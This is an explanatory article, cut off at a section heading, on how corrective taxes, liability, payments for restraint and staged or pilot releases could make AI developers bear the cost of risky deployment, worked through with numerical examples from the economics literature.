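# Taxes, payments and liability that make AI developers bear the cost of unsafe deployment

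## Why an unregulated developer goes too far, and what a corrective charge does

A corrective charge is a payment that a government attaches to a harmful or risky activity, so that whoever does it bears the cost to others. Taxes on petrol and carbon emissions are familiar examples. In AI policy, the activity is developing and releasing advanced systems, and the harms range from cyberattacks using a company's model to national or global catastrophes. Economists and lawyers have proposed taxes, fees, liability for damage, bonds and subsidies for safety work. Each scheme has a regulator, which sets the rules and payments, and a developer, the firm that decides how far to develop a system and whether to deploy it. Economists call them the principal and the agent.

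The reason to charge developers is that they collect the revenue from a new system but bear only part of the damage it might do. This gives them an incentive to go further, or release sooner, than is best for society as a whole.

### Costs that fall on others

The idea goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou, whose *The Economics of Welfare*, first published in 1920, compared what an investment yields to the investor with what it yields to society. The two differ when someone who serves a paying customer also helps or hurts third parties, and there is no way to charge those who benefit or get compensation for those who are harmed. His examples include a landowner whose game preserve overruns the neighbour's fields with rabbits, and cars that wear out public roads. He thought the most obvious remedy was a system of "bounties and taxes".

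Economists now call such an uncounted cost or benefit an externality. Internalising it means making the decision-maker count it as its own. A Pigouvian tax does this by charging the decision-maker, for each extra unit of an activity, an amount equal to the harm that unit does to others. Cropper and Oates (1992) derive the standard result for pollution in their survey *Environmental Economics*. Firms that can use the air for free pollute until one more unit of pollution earns them nothing, which is too much. A charge equal to the harm that one more unit does to others corrects this excess.

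Not every loss is an externality in this sense. If a better machine drives down prices, the owners of old machines lose money, and some writers in Pigou's day wanted to count that loss as a social cost. Pigou called this a fallacy, because buyers gain through lower prices what the old producers lose. By the same reasoning, a corrective tax on a new AI model should reflect the harm to a hospital that loses its records to an attacker using the model, but not the losses of a software firm whose product the model makes obsolete.

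Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, apply the argument to catastrophic risk. They write that private firms take the gains from frontier development while society at large and future generations bear the risk, and that firms do not factor this risk into their decisions about scaling and release. A developer's staff and shareholders would also suffer in a global catastrophe, but they are a tiny share of those exposed, and the firm takes only their share of the loss into account.

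The potential victims of a catastrophe would struggle to pay the developer to hold back, because they include most of the population and people not yet born. Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that when bargaining costs nothing, the parties to an externality will settle it themselves and need no tax. Cropper and Oates think this has little bearing on most air and water pollution, because there are too many polluters or victims to negotiate, and the difficulty is worse for a catastrophe.

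### A developer with $6 billion at stake

In a simple numerical example, a developer chooses a level *x* between 0 and 1, which can stand for capability, research effort or number of users. All amounts are in billions of dollars. The developer earns 12*x* − 6*x*², so earnings rise quickly at first and hardly at all near *x* = 1. A catastrophe that costs other people 100 occurs with probability 0.06*x*, so the expected harm, probability times damage, is 6*x*.

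Under laissez-faire, where the developer faces no tax, payment, liability or limit, it considers only its earnings. These rise at the rate 12 − 12*x*, so it chooses *x* = 1, where they stop rising and total 6. At that level, the chance of catastrophe is 6% and the expected harm to others is 6. The social value of the project, earnings less expected harm, is therefore zero.

A planner who counted every cost would stop earlier, where the earnings from one more unit of development fall to 6, the expected harm that unit does to others. Setting 12 − 12*x* equal to 6 gives *x* = 0.5. Earnings are then 4.5, expected harm is 3 and social value is 1.5. Economists call this choice the first best. Going from 0.5 to 1 is wasteful because it earns the developer another 1.5 but adds 3 to the expected harm to others.

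Now suppose the regulator charges an ex-ante tax, owed before any harm occurs, of 6 per unit of *x*. The developer keeps 12*x* − 6*x*² − 6*x*, which is greatest at *x* = 0.5, where it pays 3 in tax and has 1.5 left. The regulator doesn't have to order the developer to stop there or know how much it earns at each level. It only needs to know the expected harm per unit. Because expected harm here rises in a straight line, a tax of 6 per unit is right at every level. If expected harm rose faster as systems grew more capable, the regulator would have to base the tax rate on the harm added by the last increase in *x*, which would exceed the average harm per unit.

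Full liability leads to the same choice through an ex-post charge, which is due only after the damage. The developer owes 100 if the catastrophe happens and nothing otherwise. If it can pay and judges the probability correctly, it expects to pay 6*x* and again chooses 0.5. The example is a special case of a model in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* (Shavell, 2010), where an injurer with a benefit *b*(*x*) and an expected harm *y* per unit should stop where the benefit from one more unit equals *y*.

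### What each charge requires the regulator to know

Both instruments are mechanisms, meaning rules announced in advance that tie permissions and transfers to what the developer does or reports. They produce the same result above only because the regulator knows the figure 0.06. In practice, much of what determines the risk is private information that the developer has and the regulator cannot observe.

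Suppose two developers look alike from outside, but one creates risk at the rate 0.03*x* and the other at 0.09*x*. Shavell shows that the best uniform tax in such a case equals the average expected harm, which is again 6. Both developers then choose 0.5, although the safer one should choose 0.75 and the more dangerous one 0.25. Each mistake lowers social value by 0.375. Liability avoids these mistakes because each developer expects to pay for its own harm, and a court needs to measure only the damage that occurred.

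A flat tax also gives the developer no reason to take precautions. Suppose that for a cost of 1 per unit of *x* the developer could test and contain its system well enough to cut the probability of catastrophe from 0.06*x* to 0.02*x*. This would save 4 in expected harm for every 1 spent, raise the best level of *x* to 0.75, and increase social value from 1.5 to 3.375. A developer that owes a flat tax of 6 per unit will not spend the money, because its tax bill would stay the same, but a fully liable developer will. Shavell assumes that a tax cannot vary with precautions, since they may be costly to verify or may come after the tax is set. A regulator with good inspectors could grant a rebate for precautions, which would narrow the gap between the tax and liability.

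The general lesson in Cropper and Oates is that the charge must fall on the harmful thing itself. A tax on each tonne of emissions gives a firm a reason to make its production cleaner, whereas a tax on its output only gives it a reason to produce less. For AI the harmful thing is risk, which can't be measured directly, so any tax has to fall on a proxy such as users or computing power.

Liability can also fall short, because victims may be unable to trace the damage to whoever caused it or may decide that a suit isn't worth the trouble. If they sue only half the time, the developer in the example expects to pay 3 per unit and goes to 0.75. In Shavell's analysis, the best response is to impose full liability on those who are sued and add a tax for the harm that liability leaves uncovered. With these numbers, and no precautions available, the tax is 3.

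He guesses that taxes suit pollution, where a unit of discharge does much the same harm whoever emits it and victims struggle to identify the source, while liability suits most accidents. This fits actual use, since Shavell (2011), in the later and broader *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, observes that corrective taxes are rare outside pollution. AI development looks more like the accidents in the precautions involved and the differences between firms, but the size of the possible damages favors taxes.

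### Paying for restraint instead

Instead of taxing the developer, a regulator could pay it 6 for each unit by which it stays below *x* = 1. The developer then receives its earnings plus 6(1 − *x*), and this total is also greatest at *x* = 0.5. Going one unit further costs the developer 6 under either scheme, in tax or in lost payment. The schemes differ in whether the regulator or the developer ends up with the money.

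| Rule | Level *x* | Developer keeps | Public budget | Others' expected position | Social value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laissez-faire | 1 | 6 | 0 | −6 | 0 |
| Tax of 6 per unit | 0.5 | 1.5 | +3 | −3 | 1.5 |
| Full liability | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Payment of 6 per unit below 1 | 0.5 | 7.5 | −3 | −3 | 1.5 |

The "others" column is zero under liability because victims expect to receive in damages what they expect to lose. Under the tax, victims bear the harm and the Treasury collects an equal sum. Cropper and Oates warn against paying that sum to victims in proportion to their losses where victims can protect themselves. A bank that expects full compensation for every AI-assisted break-in has less reason to secure its systems.

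The developer would prefer the payment to the tax. It keeps 7.5 under the payment, which is 1.5 more than it would keep without regulation, and 1.5 under the tax, which is 4.5 less. This gives the payment a political advantage, and a practical one where firms can leave. Under the tax, a developer that could move to an untaxed country for less than 4.5 would do so, and the risk would move with it. The payment also has three drawbacks that the table does not show.

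One difference between the tax and the payment is their effect on entry. Suppose a new developer must pay a fixed set-up cost, and the risks from separate developers add up. At the first-best level, its project is worth 1.5 to society before that cost, so it should enter only if setting up costs less than 1.5. Under the tax it keeps that 1.5, so its own profit leads it to enter only when it should. Under the payment it enters whenever setting up costs less than 7.5. A firm with a set-up cost of 7 would stay out of an unregulated market, where it could earn only 6. Under the payment it enters, and society loses 5.5.

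The economist Robert Kohn describes the same effect in pollution control. A payment per unit of emissions abated works as well as a tax in the short run. In the long run it attracts too many firms, each operating at too small a scale, and total emissions can be higher than without the payment. In the example, each developer under the payment runs half the risk it would under laissez-faire, so the total rises if the number of developers more than doubles. The regulator could in principle restore the right test by paying 6 to every firm that might have entered but did not. But nobody can reliably identify those firms, and many that never meant to build anything would claim the payment.

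The public must also fund the payment. Most taxes discourage some useful activity, so raising a dollar of revenue costs the economy more than a dollar. If the extra cost were 20 cents per dollar, a payment of 3 would cost an additional 0.6, reducing the social value from 1.5 to 0.9. The tax would bring in 3 that the government need not raise elsewhere, saving 0.6 and increasing the social value to 2.1. The two otherwise equal instruments would therefore differ by 1.2.

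The baseline is also a problem, because the payment rewards a developer for staying below the level it would otherwise have chosen, and only the developer knows that level. Each 0.1 it adds to the baseline raises its payment by 0.6. It might inflate the baseline by submitting optimistic business plans, or by expanding while the regulator is measuring. For example, a smaller firm that earns 9*x* − 6*x*² would choose *x* = 0.75 if left alone. If the regulator announces that this year's level will be next year's baseline, the firm does better to raise *x* to 1 this year, because it gives up 0.375 in earnings and collects an additional 1.5 later. This raises the probability of catastrophe this year from 4.5% to 6%, before the scheme has reduced any risk.

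The evidence on how this works in practice is mixed. The Clean Development Mechanism, a United Nations scheme, gave projects in developing countries saleable credits for cutting greenhouse gases. A few refrigerant factories made large profits by destroying HFC-23, a potent waste gas. Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests* puts the cost of destroying the gas at less than €1 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, while credits peaked above €24 in 2008. Nineteen such projects received over 540 million credits, about a third of the total supply. The study it covers, from the research institute Resources for the Future, found that some factories had increased production in 2001–2004, the years that set the baseline, and later received too many credits. Others received too few, and the two errors may have cancelled out. The increased production may not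 have been an attempt to inflate the baseline. Still, an AI regulator would deal with a handful of firms and one-off projects, and could not count on errors averaging out.

### When development also helps others

This section has so far considered only harm to outsiders, but Pigou's argument also applies to benefits. He called research the "most important" instance of work that is worth more to society than to the person who pays for it. Discoveries of great practical use grow out of research in unexpected ways. Many improvements can be neither patented nor kept secret, so the inventor's extra reward soon passes to the public as lower prices. AI development fits this description rather well.

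If development in the example also benefits people outside the firm by 2*x*, each unit does them 6 of expected harm and 2 of good, a net external cost of 4. The right tax therefore falls from 6 to 4. The developer then chooses *x* = 2/3, the new first best, where social value is about 2.67. Keeping the tax at 6 would hold development at 0.5 and give a social value of 2.5. With no tax, social value would be 2.

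This is the strongest case for caution about taxing AI, and its force depends on the numbers. In the example, a tax of *t* leads to *x* = 1 − *t*/12. If the true net external cost is *h* per unit, the social value lost through a wrong tax is (*t* − *h*)²/24. Overcharging and undercharging by the same amount therefore do equal damage, and small errors do very little. A tax of 6 leaves society worse off than no tax once the benefit to others exceeds 3 per unit, even though the developer still imposes a net cost on others until the benefit reaches 6. At that point the right tax is zero, and beyond it the regulator has no reason to discourage development.

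A regulator can set the tax too high through inattention. Faivre and Cen use "externality" only for harmful effects, so their table of AI externalities lists only harms. They do include slower innovation and lost productivity growth among the reasons against taxing. But a tax rate based on harms alone would be too high wherever AI also has spillover benefits.

This argument has three limits. First, customers already pay for much of the good that AI does, so counting that good again as a benefit to others would set the tax too low. Second, where the helpful and dangerous parts of the work are separable, the regulator can do better by subsidising published research and charging for risky deployment than by offsetting the benefit against the harm in a single tax. Third, the benefit matters less as the potential catastrophe gets worse. If the catastrophe does 200 in damage instead of 100, the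 best level is zero without any benefit to others, and only 1/6, at a tax of 10, with a benefit of 2 per unit. People who disagree about taxing AI may therefore agree about its benefits to science and medicine, and differ only over how bad and how likely the worst case is.

### What the simple result takes for granted

A tax of 6 brings the developer to the right level, *x* = 0.5, only under conditions that pollution often meets and frontier AI often does not. One is that the regulator knows the risk. Faivre and Cen call the probability and expected harm of catastrophes from frontier AI "inherently speculative", and there is no series of past cases from which to estimate a figure like 0.06. If the true figure were 0.12, the developer would still choose 0.5 under a tax of 6, when it should not have started at all.

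Liability can work without the regulator knowing the risk, but the developer must see the risk as the regulator does. A firm that thinks catastrophe is nearly impossible will hardly change its plans because of damages it never expects to owe. The developer must also be able to pay. Economists call a party judgment-proof if it cannot pay in full the damages it might owe. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) gives the example of an injurer with assets of $30,000, who treats a liability of $100,000 as though it were $30,000. A tax is less affected by this problem, because a developer can more easily pay a tax of 3 in advance than damages of 100 afterwards.

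The example also has only one developer, so no one else takes over what it gives up. With rivals, a firm that holds back may leave an opportunity for another.

Finally, liability depends on there still being a court to award damages after the harm, a firm to pay them and living victims to receive them. A tax collected beforehand doesn't, but someone must still put a price on the loss. The example assumes that the loss is finite by setting it at 100.

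## Taxing adoption while the harms are still being learned

The tax in the previous section was based on a fixed estimate of the chance of catastrophe. With a new technology, the regulator usually learns more over time, so it has a reason to delay adoption even when the expected benefits already exceed the expected harm. A tax then has to influence when firms adopt the technology as well as how much they adopt.

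### What a delay is worth

In a simple example, a technology yields 1 in each of two periods to the firm using it. It has a 0.1 probability of being harmful, in which case adopting it causes an irreversible loss of 15. Adopting it immediately yields 2 and carries an expected loss of 1.5, so its net expected value is 0.5.

Now suppose society learns by the end of the first period whether the technology is safe, even if no one has adopted it. Society can then wait and adopt only if it is safe, which is worth 0.9. Waiting gives up the first period's yield and a tenth of the second's, 1.1 in all, but avoids the expected loss of 1.5. The gain from waiting comes entirely from learning whether the technology is safe. Without that information, adopting in the second period would yield 1 against an expected loss of 1.5, which is worse than never adopting.

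A firm that bears a fifth of the harm values immediate adoption at 1.7 and waiting at 0.9, so it adopts now. Without a charge, it would wait only if it bore more than 11 of the 15. A charge on first-period adoption must exceed the difference of 0.8 to make it wait. A Pigouvian tax equal to the expected harm to others, 0.1 × 12 = 1.2, is more than enough.

To make the firm wait, the charge has to end once the news is good. If the firm owed 1.2 whenever it adopted, the charge would exceed the second period's yield, and waiting would be worth nothing. Adopting at once would still be worth 0.5, so the firm would do that. No constant charge makes this firm wait, because it adopts immediately if the charge is below 1.7 and never adopts if the charge is above that.

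### When time reveals the danger

The MIT economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply this reasoning to a whole economy in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. Their model has many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose quality grows faster. The new technology may cause a disaster. If it does, every sector using it suffers damage in proportion to the technology's quality, on the assumption that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. Only some sectors can then switch back. They give the example of language models in secondary schools, which may be impossible to remove even if they turn out to harm learning.

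In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn about the danger simply by seeing years pass without a disaster. Let *μ* be the probability that a disaster is coming, given that none has come yet, and *λ* the yearly rate at which it would arrive. Then *μ* falls at the rate *λμ*(1 − *μ*). In their illustration, *μ* starts at 20% and *λ* is 0.05, so a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without one, *μ* is about 8%, and after 40 it is about 3%. The decline is the same however many sectors have adopted the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this as a simplification, since people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption.

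A planner switches a sector to the new technology when the extra output it would gain now exceeds the expected loss from being unable to switch back after a disaster. That loss is the current chance of disaster, *μλ*, times the probability *η* that the sector can't switch back, times the discounted value of what it would then lose. The least dangerous sectors switch first. Others follow, slowly at first and then faster, as *μ* falls and the technology improves.

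In the illustration, the old technology grows at 2% a year, the discount rate is 4%, damages are one to five times a sector's output, and there is an even chance of getting stuck. Under these assumptions, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster.

Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster growth in a technology is a reason to adopt it more slowly, but only where its possible damages exceed its output. One reason is that the possible damage grows with the technology. The other is that faster growth puts more of the technology's value in the distant future, so a short delay sacrifices little of it. In sectors where damages are smaller than output, faster growth is a reason to adopt the technology faster.

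Without government intervention, firms apply the planner's rule but count only the damage they would suffer themselves, so they adopt too early. In one version of the illustration, private damage is the square root of social damage. With the slower-growing technology, the formulas then imply that about 92% of sectors would use the new technology after 30 years, when the best share is about 29%.

A tax on use can close this gap. For each sector it should equal

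*τ* = *μλη*(*δ* − *γ*)*Q* / (*ρ* − *g*),

where *δ* is the social damage per unit of quality, *γ* the part the firm bears, *Q* the technology's quality, *g* its growth rate and *ρ* the discount rate. Like the 1.2 above, this is a probability times the harm to others. It falls as quiet years pass and rises as the technology improves, and it eventually shrinks to nothing only if *λ* exceeds *g*, meaning that people learn faster than the technology grows.

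The formula is extremely sensitive to assumptions about growth. In a sector whose damages would be four times its output and whose firms would bear half of them, the tax after 30 years is 19% of output with a technology that grows 2.6% a year and 132% with one that grows 3.8%. The higher rate is so close to the discount rate that damages far in the future count almost as much as damages today. Nobody can forecast AI's contribution to growth that precisely, so the 40 and 60 years are better read as an illustration than as a timetable. Acemoglu and Lensman also stress how uncertain the parameters are.

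### Why one tax may not be enough

The formula gives a different tax for each sector, which requires detailed knowledge of damages, so a regulator might prefer a single rate. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a single rate can delay adoption but cannot change the order in which sectors adopt, because that order depends on the damage firms expect to bear themselves. If it differs from the order of social damage, no single rate is fully right. They give the example of AI-made disinformation on social media, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms.

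In the two-period example, a common charge on adoption can leave society worse off than no tax. Suppose the firm above is a social media platform, and add a manufacturer whose AI system, if harmful, would do damage of 4, all to the manufacturer's own plant. For the manufacturer, adopting now is worth 1.6 and waiting is worth 0.9, both privately and socially, so it should adopt now. But any charge above 0.7 makes it wait, while the platform waits only if the charge exceeds 0.8. A common charge of 0.75 therefore delays the manufacturer but not the platform, which is the firm that should wait. A charge of 1.2 delays both, which gains 0.4 from the platform and loses 0.7 from the manufacturer.

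Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a different rule for such cases, called a regulatory sandbox. Sectors below a certain level of social damage may adopt the technology freely, and the regulator bars the rest until a set date. In the example, the platform would have to wait one period, while the manufacturer could adopt freely. They prove that in their model, when firms in every sector bear less than the full damage, some rule of this kind always improves on laissez-faire. They also prove that combining it with a tax does better still. The regulator has to know roughly which sectors are dangerous. Acemoglu and Lensman think this is reasonable to assume, and point out that the European Union's AI Act already sorts uses by risk.

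### When only use reveals the harm

Delaying AI adoption is worthwhile only if its harms can be discovered in the meantime. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024, published in *Economic Policy* in 2025), the Toronto economist Joshua Gans replies to Acemoglu and Lensman, who assume they can. He calls this assumption "lab learning" and asks what follows if harms surface only through use. The journal's plain-language summary, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, lists misinformation, disruption to education and job losses as harms that are hard to assess without real deployment. Gans argues that laboratory tests can detect an AI system's direct effects, but not those that depend on how people adapt to it.

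His model also has two periods. If the technology is harmful, the chance of finding that out in the first period equals the share of potential use that has gone ahead, from zero with no use to certainty with full use.

Suppose first that adoption is reversible. In the example, a harmful technology does 15 in harm in each period of full use, and none once people stop using it. Full use in the first period yields 1 against an expected harm of 1.5, a loss of 0.5. But it also reveals whether the technology is harmful, which makes the second period worth 0.9, for a total of 0.4. Waiting is worth zero, because society learns nothing and faces the same expected loss from adopting a period later. The right choice is therefore to adopt the technology to learn whether it is harmful, even though everyone expects it to do more harm than good at first. If society could learn this just by waiting, then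 waiting would be worth 0.9 and would be the right choice.

In this version, the best policy is either full use or none. With less than about 36% of full use, a period without bad news isn't reassuring enough to justify carrying on, so society has run the risk for nothing. Above that level, the information gained from each additional user is worth more than the expected harm.

Part of the case for caution returns when adoption is irreversible. Gans finds that the chance to learn is then a reason to adopt more slowly if the expected benefits initially exceed the expected harm. If they don't, the chance to learn can be a reason for limited adoption where society would otherwise not adopt at all.

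So far the assumption has been that a small trial is unlikely to reveal whether the technology is safe. A different assumption changes the answer. In the earlier case of a harm of 15 on adoption that nobody can undo, suppose that harm is proportional to use and that a pilot covering 10% of use reveals whether the technology is safe. The pilot yields a benefit of 0.1 and an expected harm of 0.15. Society then adopts fully if the technology is safe and stops if it isn't, which adds 0.9. The total is 0.85, compared with 0.5 from full adoption at the start, and is almost as good as learning for free.

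| How the truth emerges | Cost if harmful | Full use now | Wait | 10% pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With time | 15 on adoption | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.85 |
| Through use; a 10% pilot is enough | 15 on adoption | 0.5 | 0 | 0.85 |
| Through use; chance equals share in use | 15 on adoption | 0.5 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Through use; chance equals share in use | 15 per period of use | 0.4 | 0 | −0.05 |

The pilot's value depends almost entirely on how likely it is to expose a harmful technology. It beats full adoption if that chance is at least 72%, but it is nearly worthless at 10%, the figure in Gans's model. In an opinion piece the same year, *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) recommends small-scale experiments over a pause. That advice makes more sense if pilots are likely to expose harm than it does in his own model.

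A tax can also lead a firm to run the pilot. The firm that bears a fifth of the harm values full use at 1.7 and the pilot at 0.97. A first-period charge of 1.2 for full use and 0.12 for the pilot, which involves a tenth of the use, lowers these to 0.5 and 0.85, the social values. The firm then chooses the pilot, provided that it owes nothing later if the technology proves safe. With several firms, each might wait for a rival to run the pilot, because a firm that waits and reads the results gets 0.9 instead of 0.85. The regulator would then have to waive a little of the charge for whichever firm goes first.

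### Choosing between two technologies

A technology that gets ahead early can be hard to replace. This is the background to *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans 2024, published in the *Journal of Public Economics* in 2025), which gives the example of light-water nuclear reactors. The US Navy chose them for submarines, private companies then developed them for power stations, and heavy-water designs that were probably safer fell behind.

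The model has two competing technologies and a fixed number of scientists, who choose which one to work on. Each technology can improve by one step per period, and some sectors are better suited to the first, others to the second. Either may turn out to be harmful, and the chance of discovering the harm is again the share of sectors using the technology. Suppose each step is worth 1 and the harm is 1.5. Society should then abandon a harmful technology that has advanced one step, but use it after two steps, when its benefit of 2 exceeds the harm. So it can make sense to keep scientists working on a technology known to be harmful, in the hope that its benefits will outgrow the harm.

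Gans shows that a tax on the technology's seller, equal to the expected harm given what people have learned so far, leads to the best choices at the start of the second period. Firms adopt the right technology, and scientists divide their effort correctly without a separate charge on research. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, summarise the result as "unrestricted ex-ante Pigouvian taxation achieves the first best".

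"Unrestricted" means that the regulator can set a separate charge for each technology in each sector, and can tax a technology that nobody has tried, on suspicion alone. The result also depends on several other assumptions:

- Everyone agrees on the probability of harm, an assumption that Guerreiro and colleagues drop.
- Harm is no more likely than not, and costs between one and two steps of progress. First-period adoption is then worthwhile even before anyone has learned anything.
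- Firms can switch technologies freely between periods.
- The chance of a research success is *s* raised to a power between 0 and 1, where *s* is the share of scientists working on that technology. Scientists go where the average reward is highest, while society cares about what one more scientist adds. With this formula the second is a fixed fraction of the first, so both point to the same division of effort.

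Gans also assumes that the harm a technology does in a sector is proportional to how useful it is there. One rate per technology, applied to each sector's output, is then enough, so his model avoids the ordering problem that makes a single tax fail in Acemoglu and Lensman. A platform that profits from disinformation while doing great harm to everyone else does not fit this assumption.

Gans doubts that a regulator could tax a technology on suspicion of harm, and also considers a regulator that can tax only proven harm. Suppose the first technology is harmful and has advanced two steps, so it is worth 0.5 after accounting for harm. The second has advanced one step and has a 20% chance of being harmful, so it is worth 0.7. The first should serve about 42% of sectors. If the regulator taxes only the proven harm, the second appears to be worth 1, and too many sectors move to it even though it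 is untested, leaving the first with only 33%.

Liability does better here because firms anticipate damages that no court has yet awarded. Even if a firm can pay no more than the technology earns, the first technology's share is 38%. Gans finds that, under these limits, liability always does at least as well as the tax, and the tax at least as well as a ban on adoption. But this ranking applies to harms that a better product can outweigh. He accepts that the case for bans grows stronger when the harm exceeds the most the technology could be worth, as it would in a catastrophe.

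### Which assumptions fit AI releases

Developers can find some of a new model's risks before release. They hire experts to attack their own systems, a practice known as red-teaming, and can test whether a model finds software flaws or gives useful help with a biological weapon. A delay helps with these risks if someone uses it for testing. Waiting alone reveals less than Acemoglu and Lensman assume, because the technology keeps changing. If a drug is used for ten years without apparent harm, that is good evidence that the drug is safe, but a year without apparent harm from today's models is weaker evidence about next year's more capable ones.

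Effects on schools, politics and jobs are closer to Gans's assumption. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same argument about AI risks in general when he told an interviewer that the only way to deal with them is to "ship product and learn". But developers often skip the small trials they could learn from. ChatGPT, for example, reached 100 million users two months after its launch.

Restricted releases come closer to the 10% pilot. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave a limited group access to its Claude Mythos model. Guerreiro and colleagues describe it as a way to gather information about risks before wider deployment. Anthropic did this without a tax, but in the two-period example, an untaxed firm would choose the pilot only if it expected to bear about three quarters of the harm, whether through lawsuits, lost customers or its managers' conscience.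 A regulator can't assume that every developer expects to bear that much.

Whether a release can be reversed depends partly on how the developer makes it. A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off or restrict it, but a company that publishes the model's weights, the numbers that define a trained system, cannot recall the copies. By the reasoning above, publishing the weights should incur a higher charge for the same expected harm in the first year, because the harm continues after the regulator learns of it. Even a model that the company can switch off may have lasting effects, such as a generation of students who never learned to write without it.

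The assumption that a pilot does harm in proportion to its size is most doubtful for the gravest risks. Ten percent of users probably spread about 10% of the misinformation, but a single user may be enough to carry out a disastrous cyberattack or build a biological weapon. If a harmful technology does its full damage of 15 even in a pilot, the pilot is worth −0.4 at best, which is worse than never adopting. A limited release helps against such dangers only if the developer chooses its users carefully, and a charge per user would leave most of the risk untaxed.

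## When the developer and the regulator disagree about the risk

The taxes in the previous section depend on a shared estimate of the danger, which does not exist for AI. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, resigned from Google to speak openly about AI's dangers. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, and Richard Sutton, both Turing Award winners like Hinton, think such fears are overblown. Guerreiro and colleagues give these examples and ask how to regulate a developer that sincerely believes its system is safer than the regulator thinks.

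### An optimist under full liability

Suppose the developer in the running example believes that the chance of catastrophe is 0.02*x*, a third of the true 0.06*x*. Under full liability it expects to pay 2 per unit and stops at *x* = 0.83, where 12 − 12*x* = 2. Social value there is 0.83, compared with 1.5 at the first best and zero under laissez-faire. Tripling the damages to 300 would bring the developer back to 0.5, but the regulator would have to know that the developer's estimate is a third of the truth, and no multiple would change the choice of a developer that is certain nothing will go wrong.

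A tax of 6 per unit, paid in advance, avoids this problem. The developer owes it whether or not harm occurs, so it chooses 0.5 regardless of what it believes about the risk. This result assumes that the developer suffers none of the harm itself and cannot test its system before deciding on a full release. When Guerreiro and colleagues drop both assumptions, the tax has problems too.

### Two thresholds for release

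The model has one developer, *N* households and two periods, the short run and the long run. A household gains *u* in each period it uses the system. As the only seller, the developer can charge each user *u* minus any harm *i* that the user expects from the system. The price only moves money from users to the developer, so it does not affect social value.

Each additional user also harms everyone else, including people who don't use the system. For example, social media algorithms may polarise opinion and distort an election. Let *e* be the expected harm per person from one more user. The developer suffers χ times as much as a household does, so it escapes the harm if χ is 0 and suffers like anyone else if χ is 1.

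For each user, the developer gains *u* − *i* and loses χ*e*. It therefore releases the system to everyone as long as

χ*e* ≤ *u* − *i*.

A planner also counts the harm to the *N* households, and releases it to everyone only as long as

(*N* + χ)*e* ≤ *u* − *i*.

Suppose the user value is 10, there is no harm to users themselves, *N* = 99 and χ = 1. The developer then releases everything as long as the expected harm per person is below 10, while the planner does so only if it is below 0.1. At an expected harm of 5, the developer would still release the system, even though each user would bring a benefit of 10 and a harm of 500. The gap is wider if the developer is optimistic, because it applies the rule to its own, lower estimate of *e*.

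Harm to users matters less if they expect it. If they expect 4 of harm, they pay only 6, so the developer's threshold falls to 6 and the planner's to 0.06. But users may overlook the harm, perhaps because the system exploits their lack of self-control. They then still pay 10, so the developer's threshold stays at 10 while the planner's falls to 0.06. The regulator then has to measure harm to users as well as harm to others.

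### How large a test

When the expected harm exceeds the planner's threshold, the planner can still run a pilot in the first period and decide on full release in the second, which Guerreiro and colleagues call beta testing. In their model, the chance of learning something from *m* test users is (*m*/*κ*) raised to the power *α*, where *κ* is the number of users that guarantees an answer and *α* is below 1.

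Suppose that the system in the earlier example of 99 households is harmless with a probability of one half and otherwise does 0.4 of harm per person for each user. The expected harm *e* is then 0.2, and each user brings 10 of benefit and 20 of expected harm. An unregulated developer releases the system at once, because its own expected harm is only 0.2 per user. It would keep selling even after learning that the system is harmful, since its own harm of 0.4 per user is still far below 10.

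Suppose also that only full use is certain to reveal the truth, that *α* is one half, and that both periods count equally. Testing on a share *s* of households costs 10*s* per household and reveals the truth with probability √*s*. Half the time the result is good, and full release in the second period is then worth 10 per household. The net value of the test is therefore 5√*s* − 10*s* per household, which is greatest at *s* = 1/16. The planner tests on about 6% of households, has a one in four chance of learning the truth, and gains about 0.63 per household. If the test reveals nothing, the planner keeps the system off the market.

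This result holds only if *α* is below 1, which means the first few users reveal the most. If the chance of learning equalled the share in use, as in Gans's model, the test would be worth 5*s* − 10*s*, which is negative at every size.

### Taxing a developer that may be too hopeful

The first option is a tax that the developer pays at the end of each period for the actual harm to all households. If the developer shares the regulator's beliefs, it expects to pay *Ne* per user and keep *u* − *i* − χ*e* − *Ne*. The planner puts the same value on a user, so the developer makes the planner's choices about testing and release.

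An optimistic developer expects to pay less in damages. Suppose it puts the chance that the system is harmful at one in six, a third of the regulator's estimate. It then expects 6.67 per user in damages and harm to itself, less than the price of 10, so it skips the test and releases the system to everyone. By the regulator's estimate, this loses 10 per household in the first period. Full use then reveals whether the system is harmful, and because a fully liable developer withdraws a harmful system, the second period is worth 5. The total is −5, which is worse than never releasing the system.

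The regulator could instead charge the developer in advance for the harm the regulator expects. An optimistic developer would still underestimate its own share of the harm, χ*e*, so the tax must include a surcharge of χ times the difference between the regulator's and the developer's estimates. In the example, this surcharge is about 0.13 on a tax of 19.8. Without it, even a developer that was certain its system was harmless would release it only up to an expected harm of 0.101 instead of 0.1. The error would be negligible with millions of households and zero with χ = 0.

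The developer's expectations about the test matter far more. The developer thinks the system has a five in six chance of proving harmless, so it values a conclusive test at 8.33 per household, while the regulator values it at 5. Even if the tax on current harm is exactly right, the developer tests on 17% of households, and the net value of testing falls from 0.63 per household to 0.35.

Guerreiro and colleagues show that another surcharge, equal to the amount by which the developer overestimates the test's value, can correct this. For a test of the right size in the example, the ordinary tax is about 123 in total and this surcharge is about 83. The developer then makes the same choices as the planner, but the regulator can calculate the surcharge only if it knows what the developer believes. If asked, the developer has an incentive to claim that it is as worried as the regulator, to avoid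 paying the surcharge.

### One tax rate for every developer

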